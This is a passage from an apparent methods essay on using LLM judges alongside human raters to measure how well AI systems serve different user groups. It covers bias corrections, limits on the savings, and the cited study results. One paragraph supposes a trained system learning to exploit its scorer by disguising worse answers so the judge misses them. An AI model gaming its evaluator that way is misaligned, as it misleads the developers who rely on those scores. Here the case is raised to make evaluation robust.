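| 72.5% | 0.20 | 862 | 625 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 470 | 400 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 314 | 282 |

Dong and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 72.5% for GPT-4. At that level, the tuned version needs about 20% fewer human ratings, while the basic version is worse than having no judge. At 90% agreement, the tuned version needs 64% fewer.

The judge can even be the scorer used in training. The method measures the judge's bias on the final system's own answers, so a system that has learned to exploit the scorer doesn't inflate the estimate. Exploitation does make the judge less useful for reducing the number of human ratings needed. If the true win rate is 60% and the judge is right 72.5% of the time whichever answer members prefer, using the judge reduces that number by about 20%. If the system learns to disguise its worse answers so that the judge recognizes only half of them, the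 reduction drops to 5%, but the estimate remains unbiased.

This protection holds only if the pairs that people rate are a random sample of all the pairs and the researchers measure the judge's bias again for each new system.

### One correction for each group

To estimate a worst-group score, researchers should apply the method separately within each group g:

estimate_g = H_g + λ_g(J_N,g − J_n,g)

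Here only members of group g supply H_g, and the judge rates answers on behalf of that group. Calculating one correction from everyone's ratings is cheaper, but it can leave a minority's score biased. Suppose a judge overstates the new system's win rate by 2 points for a majority that makes up 80% of raters and by 12 points for the remaining 20%. The pooled correction subtracts 4 points from both groups. The overall average is then right, but the majority's figure is 2 points too low and the minority's is still 8 points too high. If half the minority prefers the new system, the corrected figure is 58%. More ratings wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the average bias more precise.

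*LLM-as-a-Demographic* gives reason to expect such differences between groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven judge accuracy can bias evaluation, and extends its correction method to let error rates vary between kinds of output.

When each group's correction is estimated separately, ratings from a large group can't make a small group's estimate more precise. A group with 50 raters gets an estimate based on those 50 raters, plus whatever information the judge adds. Researchers could compromise by moving each group's correction part of the way towards the pooled one. This reduces noise but brings back some of the bias, usually most for small, unusual groups.

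### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that, when verdicts are binary and the rated items are a random sample, no unbiased method can beat the tuned estimator unless it models how verdicts depend on the prompt. The judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most a fraction ρ², however many verdicts it supplies. The same limit applies within each group.

Their best-known result applies when a judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, as when a new model is better at a task than its judge. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human ratings. This limit doesn't automatically apply to a head-to-head comparison in which the new system wins about half the time, because even a mediocre judge will agree with members more often than that. A judge with 90% agreement on balanced choices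 can therefore reduce the number of human ratings by 64%.

In practice, the savings in human ratings have been modest. Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert verdicts, and found that it could have saved at most just under half the human ratings. They also report that earlier applications rarely increased the effective number of ratings by more than 50%.

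A judge can agree with people often without reducing the number of human ratings needed. Suppose members prefer the new system in 90% of pairs, and a judge picks it at random 90% of the time. The two will agree on 82% of pairs, but their correlation is zero, so the judge's picks can't replace any human ratings. Even a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can be biased by up to 10 points in either direction, and the bias can differ between systems. Its uncorrected scores could therefore rank two systems wrongly even if their true scores differ by almost 20 points.

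### Gaps between groups look larger than they are

Many researchers will also want to report whether the groups have become more equal. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest scores. All six overstated the differences in simulations, because sampling noise pushes the groups' measured scores apart. For the variance between groups, the size of the error is known:

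expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the sampling variance from the measured variance between groups corrects for this noise. Suppose five groups of 200 raters report win rates of 50%, 53%, 55%, 57% and 60%. The measured standard deviation is 3.8 points. Sampling noise alone would produce about 3.5 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With only five groups, this estimate is uncertain, but the data don't establish a large inequality between groups.

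Confidence intervals need a further correction. Researchers often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the existing ratings many times and measuring how much the result varies. Each resample adds noise to what is already in the ratings, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the usual amount from each sample's result. In a simulation with 100 equally well-served groups of 50 people, this second correction raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value of zero from 0% to 99.7%. When the groups differed, the share rose from 68% to 95%.

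The second correction can change a conclusion. On US census data, a classifier that predicts high incomes appeared to have significantly different true positive rates across racial and age groups. After both corrections, the intervals for these differences included zero.

None of this corrects the downward bias of the minimum, and the variance doesn't identify the group that is worst off.

### A judge from another developer

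Some developers will decide that they can't afford a full human study. The usual substitute is a judge from another company. Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, did this with a small medical assistant trained partly on scores from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the original and trained versions on 100 difficult scenarios. These are the gains on a scale from 0 to 1:

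| Quality | Gemini, the training judge | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within medical topics | +0.400 | +0.400 |
| Safety | +0.147 | +0.040 |
| Helpfulness | +0.054 | −0.044 |
| Combined score | +0.220 | +0.159 |

The two judges agreed exactly on the quality that was easiest to check but disagreed about whether the assistant had become more or less helpful. The combined score hides this disagreement. Satisfaction is probably more like helpfulness than like staying on topic, so it may be the kind of quality a training judge scores least reliably. However, Madan used Claude's scores to choose the trained version from fifteen candidates, so Claude's gains may be slightly inflated too. No people rated the answers, and the scores were for principles of conduct, not groups of users.

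Comparisons that include human ratings are rarer. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain mathematics more engagingly. A Qwen model labelled the training data and judged the results. Three annotators then labelled answers to 100 problems, and GPT-4o judged answers to 500. The table gives the percentage of answers that each rater called engaging.

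| Rater | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, same 100 problems | 46 | 85 | 39 |
| Annotator 1 | 39 | 68 | 29 |
| Annotator 2 | 62 | 91 | 29 |
| Annotator 3 | 80 | 94 | 14 |
| Majority of annotators | 64 | 87 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, 500 problems | 84.2 | 96.8 | 12.6 |

Every annotator saw the improvement, so it was real, but the judge related to the training showed a gain 16 points larger than the human majority did. Shen and colleagues write that GPT-4o's results closely match the original judge's in direction and scale, but only the direction matches, since the original judge's gain in the main experiment was about 37 points. GPT-4o rated so many of the original answers as engaging that it could not have recorded a gain above 15.8 points, so its low figure isn't evidence of a small improvement. An independent judge can evidently also show a smaller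 gain than human raters do.

Using a judge from a different developer removes errors specific to the training scorer or its model family, but not errors that most language models share, such as a common stereotype of what a group likes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that studies of different model families report biases in the same directions, which it calls suggestive. Hossain and colleagues also measured errors shared by models from different companies. A second judge is therefore more informative when it disagrees with the training scorer, since both may be wrong when they agree. If the second judge measures no gain where the training scorer measures a large one, the developer has a reason to pay for human ratings.

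### Better labels for people whom models simulate badly

Another inexpensive check is to train a new scorer on labels from people who had no part in training the first. This removes errors specific to the first annotators, but not those that both scorers share.

Developers can also spend a limited budget on the training labels themselves. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a language model that guesses each person's choices from a profile, then buy true labels for the comparisons where the guesses are probably worst. If p is the model's probability that the person prefers the first response, and μ is the average probability from three larger models, the expected squared error is

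μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, multiplies each possible label's expected improvement by a weight that is higher for people whom the model represents badly and for any group the developer wants to prioritize. It then collects the label with the largest result, updates the weight of the person who gave it, and repeats.

Predictive utility here measures how accurately a system predicts people's choices. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained systems recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive utility between training on AI-generated labels alone and training on true labels alone. Picking the comparisons the first model was least certain about, with the same weights, recovered only 40% to 49%. For the worst-predicted tenth of people, the new method recovered 72% to 105% of the gap.

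These results provide limited evidence about human feedback because the "true" labels for the training experiments came from a dataset of synthetic preferences. Thirteen people ranked some of the systems' answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they placed the new method about level with training on all the true labels (average ranks of 2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best). But they judged how well an answer suited a fictional persona, not whether they liked it themselves. The priority weights also had little effect after training. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied them, no measure of utility for people seen in training changed by more than 0.13 points out of 100.

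The method finds errors that the models don't share, but it can miss those they do, which matters for circularity. Suppose the first model and the three larger ones all give a 95% chance that someone prefers a response, and all are wrong. The formula puts the expected error at about 0.05, although the real error is 0.90. A comparison on which all the models are undecided scores 0.25, so the method will buy that label first. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons could reveal shared errors.

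| Check | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same scorer | Luck in the choice of prompts | All the scorer's errors |
| Judge from another developer | Those specific to one scorer or model family | Those common to language models |
| Scorer trained on separate people | Those from the first annotators' tastes and slips | Those from shared instructions or pretraining |
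| Human labels for badly simulated people | Part of the error in the training labels | Those that all the models share; nobody rates the final answers |
| Held-out members rate the final answers | All the scorer's errors | Sampling noise and faults in the panel or the question |

### Objections to human ratings

Individual raters are noisy, sometimes more so than a model. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people how well advertisements fitted the surrounding text. GPT-5's scores followed the average of the other raters more closely than those of 29 of the 36 individuals did. This is a good argument against very small panels. But the comparison still used the average of many people as its standard, and GPT-5's correlation with the overall average was only about 0.66. The study also didn't test whether GPT-5 would do as well for each demographic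 group.

Human results are also hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on executives' decisions, considers human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Newer models are harder to add once the original experts are unavailable. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by keeping the old system's answers and having each new panel rate them alongside the new system's. Some panels may rate more generously than others, but the same panel rates both systems.

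A panel may also fail to represent its group. If people under 40 make up half of a group but 80% of its raters, researchers can give the older raters more weight. This makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 784 ratings carry as much information as about 500 from a balanced panel, assuming that opinions vary about equally within both age groups. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as those that lead some people to join online survey panels. If the training labels came from the same panel provider, the reward model may have learned the tastes of people who join such panels, and the final raters will share those tastes even if they never supplied a training label. Recruiting the final raters through a different channel reduces this overlap.

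An average can conceal disagreement within a group. A 50% win rate could mean that members are indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one system and half strongly prefer the other. Asking how strongly people prefer an answer, and giving each person several pairs, helps to distinguish these cases. Researchers can also divide the group further, but this leaves fewer raters in each subgroup. If 784 people form four equal subgroups, each has 196, enough to detect a 60% win rate but not a 55% one.

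The other problem is that a judge can replace fewer human ratings in groups whose members disagree more. Suppose members split 60 to 40 on every pair, with the majority favouring each system equally often. A judge that always identifies the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen member only 60% of the time, so ρ² is 0.04 and the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by 4%.

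Style is a harder objection, because held-out raters may share the original annotators' biases. If people tend to reward long or confident answers when they read quickly, the reward model will learn that tendency, the system will produce more of these answers, and new raters will approve of them. This counts as success in these evaluations, which define group satisfaction by the answers members prefer. But a developer may care whether members would still prefer those answers after acting on the advice. Researchers can compare answers of similar length, or ask people to use an answer before rating it.

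Such considered ratings take longer and cost more, so a developer may be able to afford only a few. Dorner and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer could therefore use quick human ratings in place of the judge's in prediction-powered inference and correct them with a small random sample of considered ratings.
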